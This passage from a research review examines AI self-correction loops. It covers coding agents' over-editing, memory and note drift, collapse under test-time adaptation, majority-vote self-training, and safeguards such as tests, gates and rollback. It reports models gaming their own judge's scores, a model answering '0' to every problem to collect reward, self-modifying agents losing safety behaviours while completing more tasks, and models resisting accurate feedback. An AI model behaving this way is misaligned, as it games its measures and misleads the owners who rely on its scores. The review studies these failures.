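Most of the lasting edits did not touch the program itself. Writing tests after a fix can be worthwhile. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the official tests missed.

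The contrast with Jiang and colleagues' results suggests that a clear task and a test to pass substantially limit unnecessary editing. But the two studies used different models, tasks and tools, so confirming this would require an experiment that varied only the stopping signal.

### How much of the code was unnecessary?

An agent's patch can be large without being bloated. The median model changed 2.3 times as many lines as the developers who originally fixed the same problems, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation, and both may have been welcome.

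To measure unnecessary code, Goel and colleagues removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the official tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They graded the developers' patches in the same way. Official tests don't cover everything a fix should do, so the researchers also ran extra programs to see whether removing a block changed the software's behavior. The comparison with developers depends on which standard one uses:

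| When a block counts as needed | Needed in agents' patches | Needed in developers' patches |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it fails the official tests | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| As above, or the developer's version also has the behavior it adds | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| As above, or removing it changes any behavior the extra programs detect | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents write slightly less unnecessary code than developers by the first standard. They write more by the second, but that standard is biased toward developers because it uses their own patches to define the wanted behavior. The third is too lenient because it counts code as necessary even when it changes behavior in a way nobody asked for. The summary "about as necessary as developers' code" is fair only for the first and third standards.

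Of the code blocks that the official tests did not require and that the researchers could check, 89% changed what the software did, for example by hiding an error on inputs similar to those in the task. Reviewers therefore can't ignore unneeded code.

Little of this code came from agents failing to stop. They wrote 83% of it while constructing the fix and 11% while revising it. The share of unneeded code was 29% in revisions and 25% in the first fix. In the runs that continued after passing their tests, the patches grew from 7,269 blocks of code when the tests first passed to 7,419 at the end, so stopping at the first pass would have kept out only about 2% of the code. Over-editing and endless editing therefore need different remedies.

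Results may differ on larger tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark made up mostly of requests for whole new features in several programming languages, code accounted for 58% of the extra edits. Agents and developers again did about equally well by the first standard, at 79.7% and 78.5%. But the models that solved more of these tasks also left more unneeded code, a relationship that did not appear on SWE-bench Verified.

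### When revisions add security flaws

A program can pass its functional tests through many revisions while becoming easier to attack. In 2025, Shukla, Joshi and Syed tested this in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*. They collected 400 code samples over 40 rounds of requested improvements, using four styles of prompt, and found 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five iterations.

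Part of an increase like this may come from programs getting longer, since more code has more places for a flaw. The number of flaws can rise this way even if each new line is no riskier than the old ones, though the extra flaws still matter to anyone running the program.

Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee that the loop will end either. Contrast Security, which sells security software, had several AI agents review a feature for changing a user's email address while another agent revised the code. The reviewers saw the same central problem but disagreed about how to fix it. After three rounds and about half an hour, the loop stopped because it had reached its round limit, with the problem still there and a longer list of complaints. This was a single run by a company with a commercial interest in the subject, so it illustrates how such a loop can fail but not how often.

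If a loop stops only when no complaints are left, reviewers who want incompatible changes can keep it going indefinitely. A limit on the number of rounds will end the loop, but reaching the limit doesn't show whether the code is ready.

### When the loop's own score keeps rising

Some loops use a score to decide whether to run another round, which works only as long as the score tracks quality. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with essays. The same language model revised each essay and judged it, giving feedback and a rating. Over repeated rounds, the model's ratings diverged from those of human readers and could keep rising while the human ratings stayed the same or fell.

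Each revision responded to the judge's feedback, so the loop favored whatever the judge rated highly, including features that human readers did not value. This happened even though nobody had trained the model to deceive its judge. How severe the problem was depended on the size of the model and on how much of the conversation the writer and judge shared.

Here the loop responds well to a measurement that has become misleading. It is as if the target in the funnel experiment were printed in the wrong place, so that better aim took the marble more reliably to the wrong spot. This differs from reacting to noise, where the operator measures each miss correctly but responds badly.

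A rule that stops the loop when the score levels off gives no protection against rounds that raise the score without improving quality, because the loop continues as long as the score is rising. Checking a sample of outputs with human reviewers, or with a test kept out of the loop, would reveal the gap between score and quality.

### Loops that start themselves

By mid-2026, some developers had moved from prompting coding agents to writing programs that prompt them. In *Meet "loop engineering"*, Jacobs describes several forms of this. The simplest is a scheduled task. The /goal command in Claude Code and Codex makes an agent keep working towards a goal instead of stopping after each reply. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, said he had Codex wake up every five minutes to maintain his code repositories and direct work to parallel threads.

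These loops run outside the agent's own cycle of reading, editing and testing. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes an agent that works until it considers the task finished, and an outer program that then decides whether it is. If not, the program sends another message, starts a new session or passes the task to another machine. The outer loop can therefore keep an agent working after it has correctly decided to stop, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that many agents will then find something to change.

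The schedule affects both cost and risk. Waking every five minutes means 288 runs a day, while waking hourly means 24. If each run had, for illustration, a 1% chance of making a harmful change to code that needed none, the chance of at least one such change in a day would be about 94% with the five-minute schedule and 21% with the hourly one. The difference between checking every time and changing every time matters most here, because a run that finds no new work needn't edit anything.

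Jacobs reports that elaborate loops use more computing because each added agent makes its own calls to models and tools, but he gives no figures. Steinberger said that waking up and making a few calls is fairly cheap, and suggested hourly or daily runs for anyone who wants to use fewer tokens. He also called himself "the man with unlimited tokens", so his habits are a poor guide to what others can afford. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud, advised using extra agents only where a second opinion is worth the expense, but he recommends a separate reviewer because a model is "way too nice grading its own homework".

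Ronacher, an experienced software developer, had little success with such loops for code he cared about. He finds that models respond to a local failure by adding a local defense, such as a fallback for bad data, when it would be better to make the bad data impossible. One such defense may be harmless, but if every round adds another, the program becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. This is one developer's experience, but it fits the steady growth that Jiang and colleagues measured.

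The same loops have worked well for him in other jobs, including translating a program into another programming language. He also recommends them for speed experiments, security scans and research. A translation can be compared with the original program, which doesn't change. In a speed experiment, the loop can measure each attempt and discard the failures, so the next attempt need not build on a bad change.

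Ronacher argues that the signal driving a loop does not have to be objective, as long as it is useful enough to justify another iteration. Such a signal may work for exploring ideas that someone will later sort through. It is a weak basis for maintaining lasting code, because the loop has no stopping point if the signal can always justify another improvement.

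## What happens when a system keeps correcting its own memory or weights?

When a system revises its memory or weights badly, it can spoil every answer that follows, not just the one it is working on, and the next revision starts from the damaged version. If the system has overwritten the original, it can't go back, and small errors can accumulate, as in the random walk in the funnel experiment. Updating can still be worth the risk, because a model that never updates can lose most of its accuracy when its inputs change, and an updating model can recover much of it.

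### Rewriting the notes after every task

Many agents, like Reflexion, learn by keeping notes instead of changing their weights. After each task, the model revises a file of lessons, which the software adds to the next task's prompt. In many designs, the model rewrites the whole file each time.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that became less accurate after rewriting its own notes. The agent was working through AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, using a note-keeping method called Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 steps, its notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model scored without notes. The researchers call this context collapse. This is a single case, and Dynamic Cheatsheet still helped overall, with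 an average AppWorld score of 51.9% against 42.4% without notes.

Their own method, ACE, replaces the full rewrite with small edits:

- The notes consist of separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or misled the model.
- After a task, the model marks the items that helped or misled it, and a second call to the model draws lessons from the record.
- A third call turns those lessons into a few new items.
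- An ordinary program merges the new items into the file and removes near-duplicates.

The model never has to reproduce the items it isn't changing, so one bad output can't erase the file. ACE averaged 59.5% on AppWorld without access to any correct answers.

Even with itemized editing, the model can still write down a wrong lesson. On a test of labeling financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it could see the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it couldn't. In AppWorld, an agent gets some feedback even without the correct answers, because its code either runs or fails, while a wrong label in a financial document produces no error message.

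### Notes that get worse with each update

Notes can also get worse gradually, even when every lesson comes from a correct solution. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model then reviewed the same puzzles with their correct solutions, updating its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

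Because the puzzles were ones the model had just solved, some decline was likely by chance. In a more informative repeat of the experiment, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The first drop is within the normal variation between runs. The second is much larger, and how the puzzles were chosen can't explain it, because it came after the updates had begun.

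The researchers also gave four agents full control over their notes, including the ability to delete them, and tracked the agents' accuracy on the same kind of puzzle over 400 steps.

| Model | Without notes | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is the highest of several measurements, so comparing it with the final score exaggerates the decline. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer. After 400 steps of note-taking, two agents ended ten points lower, one ended where it started, and one gained eight points.

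Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify several ways the notes go wrong. The model merges lessons from tasks that only look alike, or drops the conditions under which a lesson applies. If it keeps seeing similar cases, its notes fit those cases too closely. Agents that could keep the raw records of past tasks scored about twice as high as agents that had to summarize every round, and letting them summarize as well did not improve their scores. But raw records keep growing, so agents would still need summaries eventually.

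The same team also tested ACE, with less favorable results. On AppWorld, ACE raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 66% to 76% with access to correct solutions, but the score was 65% without them. Putting the raw records in the prompt instead gave 73%. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, ACE lowered the score from 14% to 10% even with correct solutions. The original ACE experiments used a different model, which may explain why they found a large gain without correct solutions.

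Memories of facts can drift too. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), models repeatedly extracted and merged their stored memories about people, and errors about when or whether events had happened increased from round to round. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one made three models fail 84 to 93 percentage points more often. Removing the memory was slightly worse on questions that needed it, but a model may at least detect that information is missing, which is harder when a false memory looks like any other.

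### Documents after twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how damage builds up in 52 kinds of professional document. The edits come in pairs, with the second meant to undo the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. The table shows how closely the result matched the original, where 100 is a perfect match.

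| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The 19 models tested lost about half of the document on average, and these three did best. Someone who checked GPT 5.4's work after the first pair of edits would have seen little wrong, but if every pair had done as much damage as the first, only about 56% of the document would have survived. The damage slowed, perhaps because the most fragile details went first or because the test repeated some edits.

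Giving GPT 5.4 tools for reading, writing and running code lowered its final score to 68.3. Even with tools, the models tended to write out whole files rather than make small, careful edits. Python code was the exception among the 52 document types, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. These edits were requested by a user and required substantial changes to the documents. A loop that makes only small corrections might do less damage per round, but it may also run for far more than 20 rounds.

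### Learning from every batch without labels

A model can also adjust its weights while in use. A network trained on clear photographs may fail on images taken in fog or with a noisy camera, and nobody is there to label them. In test-time adaptation, the network updates itself on each incoming batch without labels.

The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, based on the observation that a classifier's confident predictions are more often right. It makes the model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible classes. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability. Tent works like this:

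- As the model classifies a batch, it recalculates the averages and spreads that its normalization layers use to keep internal values on a common scale.
- It calculates the entropy of its predictions.
- It adjusts the scale and shift settings in those layers, less than 1% of its parameters, in the direction that lowers the entropy.
- It applies the new settings to the next batch and repeats the process.

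For continuous use, Wang and colleagues wrote that "no termination is necessary".

The gains under real change can be large. On heavily damaged versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the frozen model got 40.8% wrong and Tent 14.3%. Most of that improvement came from recalculating the averages and spreads, which brought the error down to 17.3% without trying to raise confidence.

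Adaptation helps most where the frozen model does badly. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, reports results for a stream of images in which the type of damage keeps changing. The method Tent cut the frozen model's average error from 43.5% to 20.7%, and a later method, RMT, cut it to 13.9%. On images with added random noise, Tent reduced the error from 72.3% to 24.8%. On images that were too bright, where the frozen model's error was only 9.3%, Tent raised it to 12.2%.

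### How confident mistakes reinforce themselves

Tent's rule has no way to tell a right guess from a wrong one. Take a model with two classes, airplane and deer. Let p be the probability it gives to airplane, and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the model favors airplane and negative when it favors deer. The entropy is:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Differentiating with respect to z gives dH/dz = −z × p(1 − p). To lower the entropy, the model has to move z against this slope, which takes it further from zero in whichever direction it already lies. The formula doesn't include the true class, so if the model gives a foggy picture of a deer a 60% chance of being an airplane, the update raises that figure.

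All images share the same settings, so the push also moves other foggy pictures towards airplane. The next batch then contains more airplane predictions, and the update strengthens those too. The process can end with the model giving almost all the probability to a single class for every image. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that a model can reach near-zero entropy this way, which satisfies the rule.

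Damaged images can skew a model's predictions before this process begins. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that an unadapted model put 19% to 24% of noisy pictures into just one of 1,000 classes, where an even share would be 0.1%. Updating on entropy alone made the imbalance worse. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) found that, in both medical images and photographs, models with more skewed predictions before adaptation were more likely to collapse.

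### Turning the model off and on again

Early tests were too short to reveal much of this. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage gradually gives way to another. They kept each stream at a constant difficulty for the frozen model, so a fall in accuracy would come from the adaptation and not from harder images.

They also proposed a deliberately simple method, RDumb, which adapts as usual but restores the original weights every 1,000 batches. The table shows average accuracy on the three levels of difficulty. RDumb uses ETA as its adaptation method, and EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving important weights away from their original values.

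| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recalculated averages and spreads only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA, no resets | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA and RDumb differ only in the resets. On the medium stream, ETA scored 1.1% without them and RDumb scored 38.9% with them. EATA came close to RDumb here. With another type of network, a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on the medium stream, below the frozen model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%.

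Resets lose little accuracy because adaptation is fast. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches, then declined more slowly than it had improved. On separate test data, accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 batches, 46.4% with resets every 2,000 and 42.1% with resets every 125, so resetting somewhat late did less harm than resetting far too early. Even with resets, adapting didn't always help. On the hard stream, one of the nine networks scored 9.3% when frozen and 8.0% with RDumb.

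### When familiar conditions return

A surveillance camera sees dusk every day, so an adapting model should get better at handling dusk, or at least no worse. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, tested this by running models through the same sequence of conditions 20 times. Images of the same class tended to arrive together, as they would from a real camera. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

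| Method | CIFAR-10, first visit | CIFAR-10, 20th visit | ImageNet, first visit | ImageNet, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| RoTTA | 24.6% | 70.3% | 68.3% | 99.6% |
| TRIBE | 15.3% | 18.0% | 63.6% | 99.9% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 23.0% | 65.3% | 60.2% |

RoTTA did better than the frozen model on CIFAR-10 for six visits, then became worse. The order of the images also mattered. RMT had an error of 13.9% in the survey but 77.5% on its first visit in this test, although the frozen model's error was 43.5% in both.

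To explain the collapse, Hoang and colleagues analyzed a model that sorts points into two groups by their distance from each group's average. The model labels new points and updates the averages from its own labels. If a steady share ε of the points it labels "deer" are really horses, the deer average drifts towards the horse average and stops after covering a share ε of the distance between them. A 10% error rate, for example, moves it a tenth of the way. For the model to collapse, so that one group covers all the points, the error rate has to keep rising. The drift itself can cause this, because it puts more horses on the deer side.

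Similar classes merged first, as the theory predicts. A collapsed RoTTA model labeled almost every animal "deer" and labeled vehicles "airplane".

PeTTA, which Hoang and colleagues derived from this analysis, measures how far the model's representation of each class has moved from the original. As that distance grows, PeTTA makes smaller updates and pulls the weights back more strongly. It also penalizes predictions that differ from the original model's. A pull of fixed strength alone did almost nothing. Hoang and colleagues don't claim that PeTTA rules out collapse. Their comparison may also be unfair to RDumb, because they describe resetting it after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it after every 1,000 batches of 64.

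Recent work tries to reset more selectively. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and someone has to choose the interval. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset only when the model's predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their recent average. They restore the layers nearest the output first, since corruption from wrong labels begins there, and restore more layers when the concentration is worse. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard stream from *RDumb*. That is almost certainly a relative gain, and since RDumb scores 9.6% there, it may be only a few percentage points.

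### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Language models can train on their own confidence too. In Self-Rewarded Training, the method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model answers each problem several times. The most common answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that matches it. Earlier studies had raised accuracy by training models on their majority answers.

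The early gains make sense because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 70 of them, it favors the right answer and gives it 60% of the time. On the other 30, it favors a wrong answer and gives the right one 30% of the time. A single attempt at each problem gets 51% right on average. Training that makes the favored answer certain would raise this to 70%, but the model would then never solve the other 30. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, the probability of the favored answer approaches 1 under this reward whether or not the answer is right.

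That alone would produce a plateau. The collapse comes from the same kind of shortcut as in Tent, since a model that gives one answer to every problem always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, doing this after 846 training steps on science problems. Its reasoning correctly found that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose in one problem, and derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel in another. It gave "0" as the final answer to both and received the full reward, because all its other attempts also gave 0.

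*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote training made three Qwen models sharply worse at math problems. Its remedy is to label each question using the model's answers to a reworded version, which makes it harder for the model to earn the reward by repeating one answer pattern. All three models ended with higher voting accuracy under this method. It can't help when the model makes the same mistake on both versions.

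According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled when training without labels works. Some reported gains may not come from the voting, because models sometimes improve under meaningless rewards or have already seen the test problems.

### When self-improving agents become less safe

An agent that rewrites its notes, tools or weights to complete more tasks can lose safe behaviors that its score doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports such declines even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools.

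*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety declined over as many as 800 steps even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. It traces much of the decline to records of carrying tasks out. Harmless tasks give an agent many examples of carrying out a task and few of refusing one. Kumar and colleagues' first training set had a similar gap, since it included no right answers that should be left unchanged.

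*SEABench* (2026) compared agents before and after they modified themselves. Over 3,435 attempts each, the modified agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the unmodified ones 833 (24%). The modified agents also completed more tasks in all but one of the combinations tested, so an owner who tracked only task completion would have seen an improvement. The researchers searched for situations in which self-modification leads to failures, so the eight-point gap isn't an estimate of how much self-modification raises the failure rate in ordinary use.

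Most of this evidence comes from agents that work with text and code. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found only one case involving an agent that operates a computer through its screen. That agent, SEAgent, completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards.

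## Which safeguards make routine self-correction safer?

Routine self-correction is safest when changes depend on evidence other than the model's own opinion. A failing test is the clearest example. Without such evidence, a correction loop can still limit the damage by stopping early, blocking risky revisions or keeping the original to fall back on. Each of these safeguards also prevents some useful corrections.

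### Repairing only what fails a test

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on short Python problems. The model wrote a program and the software ran the tests. Only if the program failed did the model try again, up to four times, each time receiving the problem, its program and the error message.

Every model solved more problems this way, with gains of 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP. No model could get worse, because a program leaves the loop once it passes the tests, and the same tests are used for scoring. Dubey's fixed checks, which raised no false alarms on 127 good runs, protect sound work in a similar way.

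How much protection tests give depends on their quality. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that incomplete tests give only partial evidence that a program is correct. Faulty tests are worse because they fail working programs, which the system then tries to repair. The tests that Reflexion's agent wrote for itself often did this.

Some of the largest gains came from fixing formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at only 73.2% on HumanEval, partly because its reasoning text interfered with the software that extracts the program. Error messages were also not equally useful. Models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. The error message for a wrong result gives little information about the cause.

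Arimbur also compared repair with generating five independent programs and counting a problem as solved if any of them passed. Repair did better for two of four models, tied for one and did worse for the smallest. It used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, but mainly because it stopped at the first success, while the other method always generated five programs. By the published counts, each repair call used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens as a fresh attempt. Fresh attempts that also stopped at the first success would probably have used fewer tokens than repair. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, which tested older models, had likewise found that the gains from repair were often modest after accounting for the computation it required.

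### When good feedback isn't enough

Self-correction can fail even when an error has been detected. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with close to ideal feedback. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model could try again for up to ten rounds. In the paper's example, a model calculates that a man who loses 23 of his 58 golf balls has 35 left, but then subtracts a further loss of two from 58 instead of 35. After feedback on this mistake, the model corrects its answer to 33.

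Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly, without reaching the level that a model using all the feedback would have reached. Even the best models finished 15–25% below that level on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below it on GPQA. The strongest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and the researchers attributed most of its remaining errors to resistance to clear and accurate feedback.

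Better explanations helped Llama 4 Maverick reach 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, models could eventually have found the answer by ruling out each rejected option, but they often repeated the same one or two choices. Their responses included a claim to understand the feedback more than 95% of the time.

Models resisted feedback most when they were confident in their answers. Such resistance would protect a correct answer from mistaken criticism, but every criticism in this experiment was justified. Making the output more random and banning repeats of wrong answers both helped, but did not solve the problem. Models from late 2026 are much more capable and may use feedback better. A self-correction loop still needs a plan for errors it can detect but not fix, such as passing them to a person.

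### Stopping when the measured rates are poor

When individual answers can't be tested, a designer can measure the correction and corruption rates on past questions and use them to decide whether the system should revise at all. Liu and Meng's stopping rule, for example, allows another round of revision only while those rates meet the break-even condition.

The paper tested seven models on GSM8K, competition math problems and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. Revision raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The others, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The abstract puts the number that lost accuracy at five, which would make eight models in all, so one of its counts must be wrong.

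The models that kept their accuracy changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Liu and Meng describe this rate as a sharp boundary between helpful and harmful self-correction. That boundary can't be general, because Llama-3.1-8B gained accuracy on arithmetic in Zhang's tests despite changing 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. A limit as strict as 0.5% makes sense only for models that start out mostly right.

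Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that asks the model to verify its answer before revising it. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) had earlier promoted verifying first as a way to improve reasoning with little extra computation. Liu and Meng's prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A single pass at a 2% corruption rate can't cause a loss of more than two points, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

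With a gain of 0.2 points, the safer loop also did little more than return the original answers while using more compute. Liu and Meng conclude that prompting can prevent harm but that real gains probably require training. Kumar and colleagues' math results only partly support this, because their training also helped mainly by preserving correct answers.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) develops a stopping rule for repair loops whose verifier makes mistakes. In a stress test based on GSM8K, the rule produced valid results 60.6 percentage points more often than five fixed rounds of repair, and it used 0.72 rounds on average. That average means at least 28% of cases had no repair, so much of the advantage probably came from leaving answers alone. The paper also reports that reliable stopping depends less on the size of the estimation error than on how well the verifier separates right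 answers from wrong ones and how far the case is from break-even. Rough estimates may therefore be good enough when revision is clearly helpful or clearly harmful.

### Choosing which answers to revise

A gate decides whether to revise each answer, a choice that can't be made from an average. Zhang tested gates that decide before the model writes a revision, which avoids generating revisions that the gate would block. The gate is a small statistical model trained on questions with known answers. It uses features of the first answer, such as the answering model's confidence and whether the format is right, to predict whether revision will help.

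| Model and test | Keep first answer | Always revise | Use gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

In the first row, the gate made a harmful procedure useful. It scored 13.7 points higher than revising everything, or about 450 more right answers out of 3,270. In the second row, nearly all the gain came from revision, so comparing the gate only with the first answer would have overstated the gate's benefit. In the last row, the gate blocked a gain of 27.6 points.

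Zhang also recorded which policy a selection procedure chose for each model and test. On BoolQ, it chose the gate for 24 of 28 models, but on GSM8K it chose the gate and always revising equally often. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answer. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions that hadn't been used to tune it.

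A gate can also rely on the model's own verdicts. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes sampling nine verdicts and revising the answer if any, most or all of them are negative. It reports that self-correction guided by self-verification still largely broke more answers than it fixed. Requiring agreement should make false alarms rare if the samples err independently, but nine verdicts from one model may contain little more information than one.

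### Looking for errors inside the model

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked for a better signal in the model's internal activity. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded its activity at the equals sign, just before it answered. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from that activity the first digit the model was about to write and the first digit of the correct answer. The probes identified each digit correctly more than 90% of the time, even though the model got half of the test sums wrong. When the two digits differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake.

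Wang-Lin and colleagues' signal in Qwen tracked whether the model believed code was buggy. Sun and colleagues trained their probes on whether answers were actually right, and the best probes were more than 90% accurate. On word problems that needed only addition, the probes identified wrong steps with 80% to 90% accuracy. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and spoiled none of the right ones.

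A detector with 90% accuracy would raise mostly false alarms if only 5% of steps were wrong. False alarms did no damage in this experiment, probably because a model that can do a sum correctly tends to get the same result again. The low repair rate is the larger weakness. A calculator would fix all of these errors, so probes would be more valuable for mistakes that no calculator can check, but this experiment covers only addition.

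### Keeping a version to return to

If the loop saves the original, a bad revision can be undone. Resetting the weights of an adapting image classifier relies on the same idea. The safest default is to keep the original unless a comparison favors the revision.

In the earlier example of a model with 900 right answers out of 1,000, revision fixed 30 answers and broke 45. If a judge compares the two versions and picks the right one 90% of the time, the loop keeps 27 of the fixes and lets through only four or five of the breaks. The judge must be right more than 60% of the time for the loop to produce a net gain. This method saves no computing, because the model must write every revision before the judge can reject it. The order of the versions may also affect the judge's choice, as it did in Reitich's experiment with shuffled candidates. The loop could repeat the comparison with the order reversed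 and keep the original if the verdicts differ.

Saving each version of an answer might help a system recover correct answers that it later changes to wrong ones. *BiVerify* (2026) tests a self-correction method for math that corrected 288 wrong answers at some point, but 27 of them were wrong again by the end. Always choosing the correct saved version would have recovered all 27. But the method also needed to keep revising in other cases, since 16 right answers went wrong midway and then recovered.

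Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, combine saved versions with a limit on rounds. Their system gives each answer an error score based on agreement among five separate solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check that each reasoning step follows from the last. It then applies four rules:

- If the score changes by less than 0.05, stop.
- If the score worsens by more than 0.1, go back to the previous version.
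- If the answer returns to what it was two versions earlier, stop and choose the saved version with the best score.
- Stop after three rounds in any case.

With GPT-4, the system raised accuracy on 440 reasoning tasks from 58.4% to 79.8%, while the best competing method reached 73.6%. Removing the rollback rule lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four.

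Wu and colleagues also measured overshoot, the share of tasks in which a revision made the error score clearly worse, and oscillation, the share in which the answer flipped and then flipped back. Their system had 8.2% overshoot and 3.6% oscillation, compared with 13.9% and 8.4% for the best competitor. These measures capture behavior that final accuracy doesn't reflect, but the overshoot figures need caution because the system's own detector supplies the score. A revision that confidently replaces a right answer with a wrong one may not count. The reported rise in overshoot without rollback, from 8.2% to 15.6%, is also puzzling, because by the paper's definition a task counts as soon as its score worsens once, and rollback acts only after that.

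The tasks also suited a system that revises readily, because 360 of the 440 contained a planted error. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and the gains over the first answer were smaller on two public tests, at 7.8 and 8.8 points.

Other evidence supports a low limit on repair rounds. Across the seven models Arimbur tested on HumanEval, the first round fixed 78 of 229 failing programs (34%). The second fixed 14% of those that remained, the third 12% and the fourth 4%. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among others, reports that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. After two or three failures, starting over or asking a person for help may be more useful than another round.

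### Removing unneeded changes afterwards

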